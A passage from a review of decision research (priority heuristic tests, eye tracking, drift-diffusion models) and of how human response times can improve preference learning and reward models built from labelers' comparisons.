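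The two groups also disagreed about how to interpret older studies. Johnson and colleagues divided the number of moves between a payoff and its probability by the number of moves between gambles on the same attribute, and took a ratio above 1 as a sign that people searched gamble by gamble. Brandstätter and colleagues replied that pure search by gamble gives a ratio of 4 and pure search by attribute gives 0.5. A group split evenly between the two strategies would average 2.25, so a ratio of 2 could come from a group that mostly searched by attribute.

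The correction is fair, but it depends on averaging the participants' separate ratios. In the example given, one person makes four moves of the first kind and one of the second, and the other makes two and four. Averaging their ratios gives 2.25, but adding up their moves first gives six to five, or 1.2. A researcher would have to know how each study's ratio was calculated before using it as evidence for either side.

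### Two experiments that compared the models directly

Pachur and colleagues, who included all three of the heuristic's inventors, tested the heuristic and a generic expectation model on the same look-ups. In their first experiment, 40 students in Berlin chose one gamble from each of 24 pairs with similar expected values. They could open a box as often as they liked by holding down the mouse button. The heuristic would settle 12 of the pairs on the first attribute, six on the second and six on the third.

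It predicted 62.6% of individual choices, compared with 58.9% for cumulative prospect theory. Neither figure is high, but people's choices weren't very consistent. When they faced some of the pairs again on paper about 45 minutes later, the average correlation with their earlier choices was 0.26.

The moves between boxes favoured the heuristic more consistently. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of pair.

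| Type of move | Priority heuristic | Expectation model | Random search | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a payoff and its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 14% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 29% | 17–19% |
| Between gambles, same attribute | 25–33% | 14% | 14% | 23–26% |
| Between gambles, different attribute | 0% | 0% | 43% | 20–22% |

Pachur and colleagues found that the heuristic came closer than the expectation model on each of the first three rows. The heuristic also fitted better than random search, which the expectation model did not clearly do. But about a fifth of people's moves were of the last type, which neither model predicts. The heuristic also implies that people should open more boxes when it needs more attributes, but the average fell slightly, from 13.2 look-ups for one attribute to 11.9 for three.

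How often people opened each box was harder to explain. The expectation model had a smaller average error than the heuristic, but this is weak evidence for the model because random clicking would also produce the equal look-ups it predicts. The researchers then checked ten predictions about which boxes people would open more often. Three results supported the heuristic, two supported the expectation model and five supported neither. For example, in pairs where the heuristic stops at the minimum gains, it predicts that people will look up the minimum gains twice as often as the maximum gains. The minimum gains received 28.8% of look-ups, and the maximum gains received 28.2%.

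### Easy and difficult choices

In the second experiment, held in Basel, another 40 students chose one gamble from each of 48 pairs. Half the pairs had gambles with about equal expected values, which made the choice difficult, while in the rest one gamble's expected value was five to six times the other's. The researchers picked pairs for which the heuristic and cumulative prospect theory predicted opposite choices.

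On difficult pairs of gambles, the heuristic predicted 61.7% of choices and cumulative prospect theory predicted 37.9%. On easy pairs, the heuristic predicted 24.5% and cumulative prospect theory 74.9%. People compared the gambles by attribute somewhat more on the difficult pairs. The heuristic fitted their moves between pieces of information better than the expectation model did on the difficult pairs, and the two fitted about equally well on the easy pairs.

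Pachur and colleagues infer that people use different strategies for easy and difficult choices. The change in search gives this some support, but the choices on the easy pairs don't show that people calculated anything. A much simpler rule that adds up each gamble's payoffs and ignores the probabilities also predicted 74.9% of those choices.

The look-up counts again contradicted both models. People spent 33.6% of their look-ups on the maximum payoffs and 18.1% on the minimum payoffs, and there was a similar gap in look-ups of their probabilities. The design may explain part of this, because the minimum payoff was zero in every pair and participants had little reason to keep checking it. Each gamble also had only two payoffs, so a 30% chance of the maximum meant a 70% chance of the minimum. Someone following the heuristic could therefore get the information needed for its second step by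 comparing the probabilities of the maximum payoffs, though their look-ups would count against the heuristic.

### Why people look again

People often looked up the maximum payoffs, but these payoffs did not appear to drive their choices. Pachur and colleagues tested four models that put maximum payoffs first, including the priority heuristic with its order reversed. None predicted choices better than chance, either in the first experiment or on the 260 earlier problems. This is evidence against the assumption, which researchers usually make, that people look up an attribute often because it weighs heavily in their decision.

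Similarity between the gambles explained the look-ups better. The researchers measured how different two payoffs are by dividing the gap between them by the larger one. In the pair from earlier, the difference is 10/70, or 0.14, for the maximum gains and 15/20, or 0.75, for the minimum gains. In the first experiment, people looked more at the payoffs that differed more, with a correlation of 0.49 across the 24 pairs.

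Pachur and colleagues suggest that this is an effect of memory. Someone can remember two payoffs of about 800 as a single fact, but has to remember 800 and 1,200 separately and may need to check them again. People may instead be looking for the attribute on which the options differ most and then deciding by it. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) describes a rule of this kind, which never computes an overall value for either option. Under that rule, the extra looks would be part of the decision but would still reveal little about how much the person cares about the attribute in general.

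The finding comes from an analysis of 24 pairs that the researchers did after their main predictions had failed, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Rejecting the four models also doesn't rule out a weighted sum in which maximum payoffs count slightly more than others. But *Out of sight*, a Mouselab study of how wording affects risky choices, found a similar gap between what people looked up and how they chose. Participants looked up payoffs more than probabilities whether or not the table contained redundant information, but the effect of wording on their choices appeared only when the table had no redundant information.

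The time people spend looking at something can be a poor measure of how much it matters to them. Suppose a flat-hunter cares most about rent and is comparing two flats with almost the same rent. One glance at each rent is enough, so the person spends longer comparing the commutes. A reward model that weighted features by looking time would give the commute more weight than the rent. It might then recommend a flat with a short commute and a rent the person would never accept. To find out how much rent matters, a researcher would have to change the rents and see whether the choice changes.

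### Following the eyes

Eye tracking has produced evidence against both the priority heuristic and the step-by-step calculation of weighted sums. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* (Fiedler and Glöckner, 2012) summarises an earlier study by Glöckner and Herbold (2011), in which people mostly searched within gambles, contrary to what the priority heuristic predicts. They also looked at each number only briefly, whereas people who calculate deliberately tend to hold their gaze for longer.

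Fiedler and Glöckner then ran two studies, with usable data from 57 people who each made 50 choices. In both studies, participants averaged about 14 moves within a gamble and five to six between gambles, so 69% to 74% of their moves were within a gamble. Fiedler and Glöckner count this against the heuristic, although its inventors would predict a figure close to this. If people read everything once before applying the heuristic, 67% to 75% of their moves should be within a gamble, compared with 86% for someone calculating expected values.

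The number and order of the moves make this defence less convincing. Participants made around 20 moves per choice, while a first reading and the heuristic together need only eight to 12. If seven of the 20 moves belong to the first reading, roughly 60% to 67% of the rest were within a gamble, but the share should be at most 40% in the heuristic's choice phase. People who read by gamble and then compare by attribute should also switch direction, but Fiedler and Glöckner found no such change.

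Other results from the same studies don't fit well with step-by-step weighted adding. Only 2% to 3% of looks lasted half a second or more. People took longer when the gambles' expected values were closer, although multiplying and adding the same number of figures should take about the same time. They also looked more at larger or more probable payoffs, and towards the end they looked more at the gamble they were about to choose. Models in which evidence builds up during the decision explain more of these results, but Fiedler and Glöckner found that none explained all of them.

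Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of decision-making*, interpret these studies as evidence against lexicographic heuristics and for compensatory models. That interpretation is reasonable for the heuristics Fiedler and Glöckner tested, as long as "compensatory" doesn't mean that people consciously do arithmetic.

Layout may explain some of the disagreement with Pachur and colleagues, who point out that Johnson and colleagues drew a line between the two gambles and that other studies grouped each payoff with its probability. Either could encourage people to finish reading one gamble before looking at the other. Fiedler and Glöckner put the gambles on opposite sides of the screen, which could have the same effect. The method also matters. In the older studies that Brandstätter and colleagues reviewed, people appeared to compare gambles by attribute most often when they thought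 aloud, less often in eye tracking, and least often in Mouselab.

### Which claims failed

Each of these studies tested a decision rule together with assumptions about how it would show up in people's search, such as what they read first and what they remember. Someone who remembers all the numbers could calculate an expected value without reopening any boxes, and someone who uses the heuristic might reopen a few to double-check. When Pachur and colleagues instead assumed that people always do their first reading from left to right, both models fitted worse. This makes their original assumption more plausible, but it doesn't rule out others.

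The evidence against the priority heuristic as a general account of risky choice is strong because it doesn't come only from look-ups. The heuristic's inventors found that it fails when one gamble is clearly better. Klaus Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the heuristic's three attributes independently and found no support for it. According to Pachur and colleagues, people's preferences in that experiment responded to information that they would ignore if they followed the heuristic. Assumptions about memory or reading order can't explain that result. The heuristic may still describe how some people make some difficult choices, since in Basel it predicted difficult choices better than cumulative prospect theory did.

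Weighted adding was also a poor literal description of how people chose, because their looks were short, their attention was uneven and they took longer over close choices. These findings don't refute expectation models that economists use only to predict choices. People might also still trade payoffs against probabilities by combining the two quickly, without deliberate calculation.

The least secure claims were the linking assumptions, especially the idea that people look most often at whatever matters most to them. Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by recording people while they follow a known rule. Pachur and colleagues report that Su and colleagues (2013) did this with eye tracking. People who were weighting and adding looked at all the information about equally often. When they chose in their own way, their eye movements were very different and more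 like those of someone using a heuristic. This difference is better evidence against deliberate weighted adding than a prediction derived only from theory, though it doesn't identify which heuristic they used.

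## What eye movements show about weighing several attributes

Gambles have few attributes, which people can read in a few seconds. A laptop may have a dozen, so weighing them all takes more effort and shortcuts are more tempting. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people choose how to decide by balancing accuracy against effort. They found that people rely more on shortcuts when there are more options or less time. In the earlier example of choosing a flat, going from four options to ten adds 24 look-ups for someone using weighted adding, but only six for someone using a lexicographic rule who finds no ties.

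*Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022) reports that people under time pressure may look at each item more briefly or skip some options and attributes. They may also switch from reading about one product at a time to comparing products on a single attribute. In one study the review cites, participants used up to 20% more of the information on screen when the researchers gave them an incentive to choose what they preferred. Someone paid to compare replies in a few seconds each may therefore weigh fewer attributes than a user who will act on the reply. A preference model fitted to that person's choices would learn the trade-offs they made in a hurry.

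### Switching back and forth

Early Mouselab studies suggested that people first compare products attribute by attribute, then examine them one at a time before choosing. Later eye tracking found a less orderly process. Wedel and colleagues describe a study by Shi, Wedel and Pieters, who tracked people's eye movements as they chose between laptops in a grid of 12 rows and 4 columns. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of observations, to estimate when people were searching by product and when they were searching by attribute.

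People tended to search by product at the start and end and by attribute in between, and they switched between the two many times. They typically covered only two or three laptops or attributes before switching, and the pattern changed when the researchers swapped the grid's rows and columns. The statistical model allowed only two kinds of search, so it couldn't have detected a third. Still, the frequent switching is good evidence against the idea that people follow one rule from start to finish.

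### Looking and liking

The attentional drift-diffusion model, developed by Ian Krajbich, Antonio Rangel and colleagues, connects where people look with what they choose. In the model, evidence for each option builds up unevenly until one is far enough ahead to be chosen, and the option a person is looking at gains evidence faster. If someone likes two snacks equally but happens to look longer at the one on the left, they will probably choose that one.

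The model predicts that people will tend to choose the option they looked at longer and the one they looked at last. *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* (Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues, 2023) reports both patterns in an experiment where 39 people chose between unfamiliar objects whose cash values they had just learned. Participants chose the object they looked at last in 72% of trials and the one they looked at longer in 64%, compared with 50% by chance. But the chosen object received only 56% of the looking time, so gaze was far from a perfect predictor of choice.

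The original model treats where people look as random, although people look more at options they already favour. It also gives each option a single overall value, so it can't explain how people combine attributes.

Fiedler and Glöckner's participants looked more and more at the gamble they were about to choose. People do the same in other kinds of choice, mostly in the last half-second or so. Noguchi and Stewart (2018) point out in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* that this pattern can arise even if liking an option doesn't draw people's eyes to it. If looking at an option adds evidence for it, and people stop once one option is far enough ahead, decisions will usually end with a run of looks at the chosen option.

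Experiments that control what people see are better evidence that gaze affects choice. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* cites earlier work in which making people look at an option increased their chance of choosing it. People also use what they see out of the corner of their eye. *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) cites a finding that hiding the option a person wasn't looking at roughly doubled the bias towards the one they were looking at. Wedel and colleagues conclude that people look more at what they like and also come to like what they look at.

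Features that have little to do with quality can attract people's gaze. The review cites studies in which package design and shelf position affected people's choices, apparently by changing where they looked. If labelers similarly look longer at a reply because it is on the left, it will win some comparisons because of its position. Developers can cancel that effect on average by randomising which reply appears on which side. Randomising wouldn't help if headings and bold type drew attention to a reply on either side, and a reward model could learn to favour such formatting.

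### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

What people look at also depends on the question they are asked. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, 24 people chose between pairs of gambles such as an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70, which both have an expected value of $16.80. They also saw each gamble alone and stated a bid, the smallest sum they would accept instead of playing it.

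People who saw the same pair of gambles twice chose the safer one both times in 66% of cases, but bid more for the riskier one in 61%. In 37% of pairs, the same person chose the safer gamble twice and then bid more for the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in less than 1%.

The researchers modelled the value of a gamble as p × a^α, where p is the probability, a is the amount, and a higher α gives the amount more influence. The average α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for bids. With an α of 0.77, the safer gamble in the example is worth 8.4 and the riskier one 6.3. With an α of 1.03, the values are 18.4 and 19.1, so the preference reverses. But the riskier gamble is then worth only 70 cents more, whereas participants who had chosen the safer gamble twice bid $10.37 more for the riskier one on average. A change in weights therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

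Participants' gaze shifted slightly in the same direction as their preferences. They gave probabilities 52% of their looks when choosing and 47% when bidding, and gave amounts the rest. An earlier Mouselab experiment by Johnson, Payne and Bettman, which the paper describes, found stronger evidence that attention matters. When the researchers wrote probabilities as awkward fractions such as 399/456, people spent more of their time on the probabilities and reversed their preferences more often.

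Other results make it doubtful that looking directly determines the weights. The top attribute got 5.7 looks on average, and the bottom one got 4.8. This gap was larger than the gap between probability and amount in either task, yet the layout had no detectable effect on choices or bids. People who looked more at amounts also didn't reverse their preferences significantly more often. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate effects of either kind.

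### What this means for ratings

Developers can ask labelers to compare replies or to rate them one at a time. The gamble study tested bids rather than ratings, but in both tasks people see one option and answer with a number. Tversky and colleagues proposed that people give more weight to attributes measured in the same units as the answer, such as dollar amounts in a dollar bid. They also proposed that the most important attribute counts for more in choices than in other tasks. If so, the same labelers could show different trade-offs between the same replies depending on the format, and a reward model fitted to both kinds of data could match neither.

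Ratings also depend on what else people have seen. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which people rated flats with various rents and commutes. The gap between their ratings of a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute was smaller when the other commutes ranged from 1 to 50 minutes than when they ranged from 10 to 26. A 7 given to a reply in an excellent batch may therefore mean something different from a 7 in a poor batch. Comparing replies to the same prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Eye movements can help explain why the formats disagree, but they can't show which format reveals the trade-offs a person would endorse.

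### Three models that fit the same choices

The other options can also change how people compare two products. Suppose car A uses less fuel and car B is cheaper. Adding car D, which is slightly worse than A on both attributes, makes people more likely to choose A over B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, people favour a car once it lies between two extremes. In the similarity effect, adding a near-copy of B takes more choices from B than from A.

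The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three or more options can't produce these effects, because it gives each option a fixed score, so adding an option can't change the ratio between the chances of choosing the others. This could matter when labelers rank several replies at once, as they did for InstructGPT, because a poor third reply might change how they order the other two.

Noguchi and Stewart used findings about eye movements to build a model of how people choose between options with several attributes. People look back and forth between two options on one attribute, so the model compares one pair on one attribute at a time. They do this more often when the two options are similar, so the model compares similar options more often. The sequence of eye movements before a choice suggests that people stop comparing when one option is far enough ahead of the others, so the model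 chooses at that point too.

An option gets one point for each comparison it wins, whatever the size of its advantage, but a small advantage can go unnoticed. With the usual settings, an option with a 10% advantage wins half the time, and one with a 20% advantage almost always wins. Car D helps car A because A can beat it on both price and fuel, while B can beat it only on price. A also takes part in more comparisons because it is similar to D.

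The researchers compared their model with two rivals. In multialternative decision field theory, attention jumps between attributes, and evidence for one option suppresses evidence for similar ones. In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, each option gains evidence at a steady rate that depends on its advantages and disadvantages against the others, and attention doesn't jump between attributes.

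Noguchi and Stewart recruited 503 people to choose between products such as mouthwashes that differed in how long they freshened breath and how many germs they killed. They excluded 150 people who picked a plainly inferior product in a check question. All three models reproduced the direction of all three effects in the remaining data, but each underestimated at least one. The models' estimated accuracy on new choices was too similar to show which was best.

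These choices alone give a researcher little reason to prefer any of the three models. Eye movements do give a reason, because people's looks back and forth between two options fit a series of pairwise comparisons better than steady accumulation. But Noguchi and Stewart used eye movements from earlier studies to build their model, and didn't track the eyes of the people whose choices they used to test it. With the settings in most of their examples, the model reaches a choice after about 2.5 comparisons, while Fiedler and Glöckner's participants made around 20 eye movements per choice between gambles. Some of those movements were just reading, but the difference suggests that the model's steps don't correspond closely to people's looks.

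The model also explains more effects than its rivals, with 26 of 28 known effects by Noguchi and Stewart's count, compared with 15 for decision field theory and 14 for the accumulator. Each total includes at least one effect that requires adjusting the model. One of the effects comes from an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. They were more likely to choose the larger prize when more of the prices on their receipts fell between the two amounts. The model explains this by assuming that people compare prizes with amounts they remember. The result is impressive, but Stewart and colleagues designed the experiment to test an earlier version of the model, and the rival models do not address memory.

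### Valuing parts and valuing wholes

All three models assume that each attribute has its own value. Ryan-Lortie and colleagues tested what happens when only the combination of attributes has a value. Their objects had a top part (A, B or C) and a bottom part (x, y or z). In one condition, each part had a price and an object was worth the sum of its parts' prices. In the other, only whole objects had prices.

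| Top part | With x | With y | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | $42 | not used |
| B | not used | $14 | $35 |
| C | $28 | not used | $21 |

With A on top, y is worth more than x. With B, z is worth more than y, and with C, x is worth more than z. No set of separate values for the parts can rank these objects correctly, so weighted adding would fail whatever weights a developer chose. People judge text similarly when they like a joke in a birthday message but dislike the same joke in a letter of condolence.

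Participants looked back and forth between the two objects more often when the parts had separate prices, 1.95 times per trial compared with 1.33. They also took longer, 3.8 seconds compared with 3.2, and chose the more valuable object more often, 95% of the time compared with 89%. The object they looked at last predicted their choice better when only the wholes had prices (76% compared with 68%). The researchers suggest that models like the attentional drift-diffusion model may suit holistic judgments better. Alternatively, people may have been less sure of the values of whole objects, which they had found harder to learn, and so more easily swayed by where they were looking.

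These differences are too small to reveal how a particular person is deciding. Even when the parts had separate prices, about two-thirds of eye movements stayed within one object, perhaps because its parts were close together. When only whole objects had prices, about three-quarters did. If a researcher assumed that people who look mostly within an object are judging it as a whole, they would put both groups in the same category. Ryan-Lortie and colleagues warn that such measures are unlikely to separate the two kinds of judgment reliably in more natural settings.

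### Comparing like with like

Even when attributes have separate values, a person could combine them in two ways. They could total each option and compare the totals, or compare the options on each attribute and add up the differences. For flats A and B, the totals are 53 and 67, so A is 14 behind. Attribute by attribute, A gains 8 for rent, loses 18 for commute and 4 for size, and ties on quiet, which also puts it 14 behind. The two methods always agree when the weights are fixed, so choices alone can't show which one a person used.

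Perkins, Gillis and Rich (2024), in *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, found a way to distinguish these methods by making one harder to use. Two rhesus monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of delivery. The height of a bar showed each attribute, with a taller bar meaning a better value in some colours and a worse value in others.

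The monkeys' accuracy fell more, and their preferences were less consistent, when the two sweetness bars used different codes than when an option's own two bars did. This would be expected if they compared sweetness with sweetness rather than totalling each option. Before choosing, they also looked more often between matching bars than between the two bars of one option.

This is strong evidence that the monkeys compared matching attributes, because the researchers varied only how the codes were arranged. The researchers also argued that the monkeys used a strategy based on individual attributes because a formula that added sweetness and probability fitted the monkeys' choices better than one that multiplied the two. This argument is weaker, because a monkey that totaled each option by adding would make the same choices, so the result counts only against multiplying.

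Perkins and Rich later recorded 322 neurons in the same two monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes that is important for choices based on value. When a monkey looked at one option's sweetness bar, some neurons tended to fire more if that sweetness was high and less if the other option's sweetness was high, as if subtracting one from the other. The pattern reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey's gaze moved to the other option's sweetness bar. The researchers found no sign that these gaze-related signals combined the two attributes of one option.

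The signal was modest, with no more than about 10% of neurons responding clearly to any one attribute in this way at a given moment. The monkeys' habit of looking at better options first probably doesn't explain it, because when the researchers simulated neurons unaffected by gaze, fewer than 1.5% appeared to respond to it. But recordings can't show that the signal caused the choices, and other parts of the brain may still compare totals. The researchers note that the evidence for such a comparison is better in the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

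These findings may not apply to people choosing a flat or a chatbot's reply, because the two studies used the same two male monkeys, each of which had made tens of thousands of choices involving only two attributes. The evidence from people is mixed. Perkins and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people choosing between imaginary flats tended to compare them by attribute, while people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tended to examine one flat at a time. They also cite Ryan-Lortie and colleagues as evidence that people mostly look between options on one attribute, but participants in that study looked within an object roughly two to three times as often as between objects.

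The monkeys could also compare sweetness with sweetness in every choice. Two chatbot replies may have less in common, for example if one contains a warning and the other a worked example. Noguchi and Stewart report that people give more weight to attributes that both options share. If two bags of popcorn both list calories, but only one lists kernel size and only the other describes sweetness, people give calories more weight than kernel size or sweetness. If labelers do the same, a reward model fitted to their comparisons could undervalue a useful warning because the other reply had nothing to compare it with.

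## What response times reveal that choices do not

Few developers could give every labeler an eye tracker, but any website can record how long someone takes to choose. A quick answer often means the choice was easy. To learn more from response times, researchers usually rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

### Strength and caution

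The model treats a choice between options A and B as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. If the person prefers A, the total drifts upwards at an average rate v, the strength of the preference, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. The distance a represents caution, because a person with a larger a waits for more evidence. In this basic version v stays constant during a decision, but in the attentional version it changes with where the person is looking.

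If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. (If v is zero, the mean time is a².) The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2av. A recorded response time also includes the time the person spends reading the options and pressing a key. Researchers call this non-decision time and often treat it as a constant.

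If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Even unlimited choice data would therefore determine only the product av, so neither a nor v is identifiable from choices alone. But dividing the average choice by the mean decision time cancels the tanh and leaves v/a. Multiplying av by v/a then gives v², and dividing av by v/a gives a².

Suppose one labeler has a decision threshold a = 1 and a preference strength v = 0.5, and another has a = 2 and v = 0.25. Both pick A 73% of the time, so their average choice is 0.46 when A counts as +1 and the alternative as −1. The first labeler averages 0.92 units of time per choice and the second averages 3.70. Dividing 0.46 by these times gives their values of v/a, 0.5 and 0.125. A reward model fitted to each labeler's choices would give both the same score gap, although the first labeler's preference is twice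 as strong.

This comparison depends on setting the noise to 1 for both labelers. Someone whose evidence was half as noisy would produce exactly the same choices and response times as someone with twice the v and twice the a. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is relative to the noise in a person's thinking, but not whether one person cares more than another.

Separating v from a doesn't change which option scores highest for one person whose caution is constant, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. The separation matters more when a developer combines data from people who differ in caution, or when one person is more cautious about medical questions than about jokes.

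### Learning from one-sided choices

Response times can also help when choices are too predictable. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips don't show which products a customer mildly dislikes and which they hate, but the customer may skip the hated ones faster.

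The size of this benefit depends on how strong the preference is. If the model is right and a is known, the information about v in one timed choice equals the mean decision time. The information in an untimed choice is a²(1 − tanh²(av)), which is a² times the variance of the choice. Li and colleagues compare the same two quantities. In the table, a is 1.

| Strength v | Chance of picking A | Mean decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
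|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Li and colleagues assume that the value of an option is a weighted sum of its features, and that non-decision time is constant and known. Their software divides the average choice for each pair by the average decision time, then uses linear regression to find the weights. They tested it on finding a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated further answers from it. The software identified the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. Because the fitted models generated the answers, this result shows how much response times would help if people followed the drift-diffusion model, but doesn't test whether they do.

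Averaging works best when people answer the same question repeatedly, but a labeler may see a particular pair of replies only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a second function to predict the mean time for each pair. Any error in that prediction could distort the rewards, so they designed a loss that limits the damage. For one pair, it is

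(y − (t − m)r₀ − rm)²

Here y is the choice, t is the recorded decision time, m is the predicted mean time, r is the reward gap the software is fitting, and r₀ is a rough estimate of that gap from choices alone. The terms containing m add up to m(r₀ − r). When r₀ is close to r, these terms almost cancel, so a small error in m has little effect.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from choices with response times grows only polynomially. This is because untimed choices become almost uninformative as preferences get stronger, as the table shows. Their main analysis assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that a is known. In simulations with an unknown a, adding response times cut the mean squared error of the rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest level of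 caution and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest.

The special loss mattered less for choosing well. At the highest level of caution, the value lost by picking worse options was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with a simpler loss that used times, and 0.309 with the special loss. The researchers also tested their method on a large collection of AI-generated images, but they took the "true" preferences from an existing scoring model and simulated both the choices and the times. None of these experiments used response times from people.

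### Adapting to someone new

A developer may also want a reward model that can adapt to a new user after a few examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer takes several of the user's past choices as input and predicts the next one without further training. Sun and colleagues call adapting to unseen preferences "fundamentally impossible" when the examples contain only choices.

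The proof covers a much narrower case, a transformer with one simplified attention layer. This network multiplies each choice by the difference between the two options' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear step. Because of the tanh, the average is a curved function of the person's preferences, and no single linear step can undo the curve for everyone. First dividing the average choice on each question by the average response time makes the relationship linear, so a fixed linear step can work for any new person. To get those averages, the proof assumes that many people with the same preferences answer each question.

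The choices still contain the information that this network fails to extract. If the examples vary enough, different preferences produce different averages, and a method that can undo the curve will recover the preferences. Logistic regression on the new person's choices would do this up to an overall scale, which is enough to rank the options. The theorem is therefore a good reason to give this simple network response times, but it doesn't show that adapting from choices is impossible in general.

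The experiments suggest that response times help larger networks too. On simulated people unlike those in training, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, correctly predicted 69.4% of choices without times and 87.5% with them. On people like those in training, its accuracy fell slightly with times, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used real choices and times from 42 people, who chose between pairs of foods knowing they would get a random food from the pair they chose. For people outside the training group, adding times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with only four.

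### Averaging a crowd

Most preference datasets combine the choices of many labelers, who may disagree. Suppose 70% of labelers slightly prefer reply A (v = 0.5), 30% strongly prefer reply B (v = −2), and everyone has a = 1. The average v is −0.25, which favours B. But A wins 52% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives A the higher score. Dividing the group's average choice by its mean response time doesn't fix this, because the result is about 0.04, which still favours A.

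Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve the problem by weighting each choice according to its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting that makes the average of the weighted choices equal v for every value of v, so it also gives the right average for any mixture of people. It works even if each labeler is anonymous and answers only once. The labelers must all have the same a, which the researchers estimate mainly from how rare very fast answers are. A few labelers who clicked without reading would therefore make everybody look less cautious.

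Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They treated the choices as anonymous and tried to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between their estimate and the target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The angle between the estimate and the target fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

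The target was the average of Bradley–Terry models fitted to each person's choices. Each model multiplies the strength of a preference by the person's caution, so the target gives extra weight to cautious people. Getting closer to this target is useful evidence that response times reduce the distortion from combining data from different people, but it can't confirm that the method recovered the average strength of preference. Whether a developer should want that average is a separate moral question. In the example with 70% and 30%, a majority vote would choose A.

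### Half a choice per person

The same money experiment provides a simpler test with human response times. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitted a separate model to each of 100 people, using 100 choices for training and about 40 for testing. For a choice z, a response time t and a fitted value g, their loss is tg²/2 − zg, which is smallest when g equals z/t. Averaged over many choices, the loss is smallest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The method therefore applies to any model that gives a formula for that ratio.

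The drift-diffusion model predicted 6.3% of the test choices wrongly when it used response times and 7.5% when it didn't, a difference of about half a choice per person. A rival model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, was wrong on 12.2%. Such gains aren't guaranteed, since the drift-diffusion model that Cousins and colleagues tried on kidney choices did no better than logistic regression.

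Adding response times also changed the estimated trade-offs between money and delay. For almost 90% of participants, the estimates with response times implied more patience, meaning that delay reduced the value of money less. Echenique and colleagues find these estimates more credible because they come with better predictions. But under the drift-diffusion model, estimates with and without response times should recover the same trade-off, because caution multiplies the weights on money and delay equally. Random error would usually make some people look more patient and others less, so a shift in the same direction for nearly everyone suggests that the model is wrong in a way that affects the two methods differently.

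### Reading, length and distraction

People can read two sums of money almost instantly, but they may spend a minute reading two chatbot replies and only a second judging them. Including the reading time can distort the estimates, even if it is the same for every pair. Suppose a = 1 and one preference is six times as strong as another, with v = 3 and v = 0.5. If the recorded times include one extra unit for reading, dividing average choice by average time gives 0.75 and 0.24, so the first preference looks only about three times as strong.

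The order of the two preferences stays the same, which fits a finding by Li and colleagues that ignoring non-decision time barely affected how well their software found people's favourites. Sawarni and colleagues state that misjudging this constant has only a small, second-order effect on their estimates. But their loss protects only against errors in the predicted mean time m, not errors in the recorded time t. If every t is too long by the same amount, m will be too long as well, and the average of t − m will still be zero. The fitted reward gap is then the average choice divided by a mean time that is too long, as in the example above.

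Reading time that varies with the text can reverse the order of estimated preference strengths. If a preference has v = 1 but the replies take three extra units to read, its estimated strength is 0.20. A preference half as strong, between replies that take almost no time to read, would get 0.5. A reward model trained on these times could underestimate how much people care about whatever long replies tend to contain. Distraction has a similar effect, because when a labeler answers a phone call during a comparison, the longer response time makes the choice look difficult.

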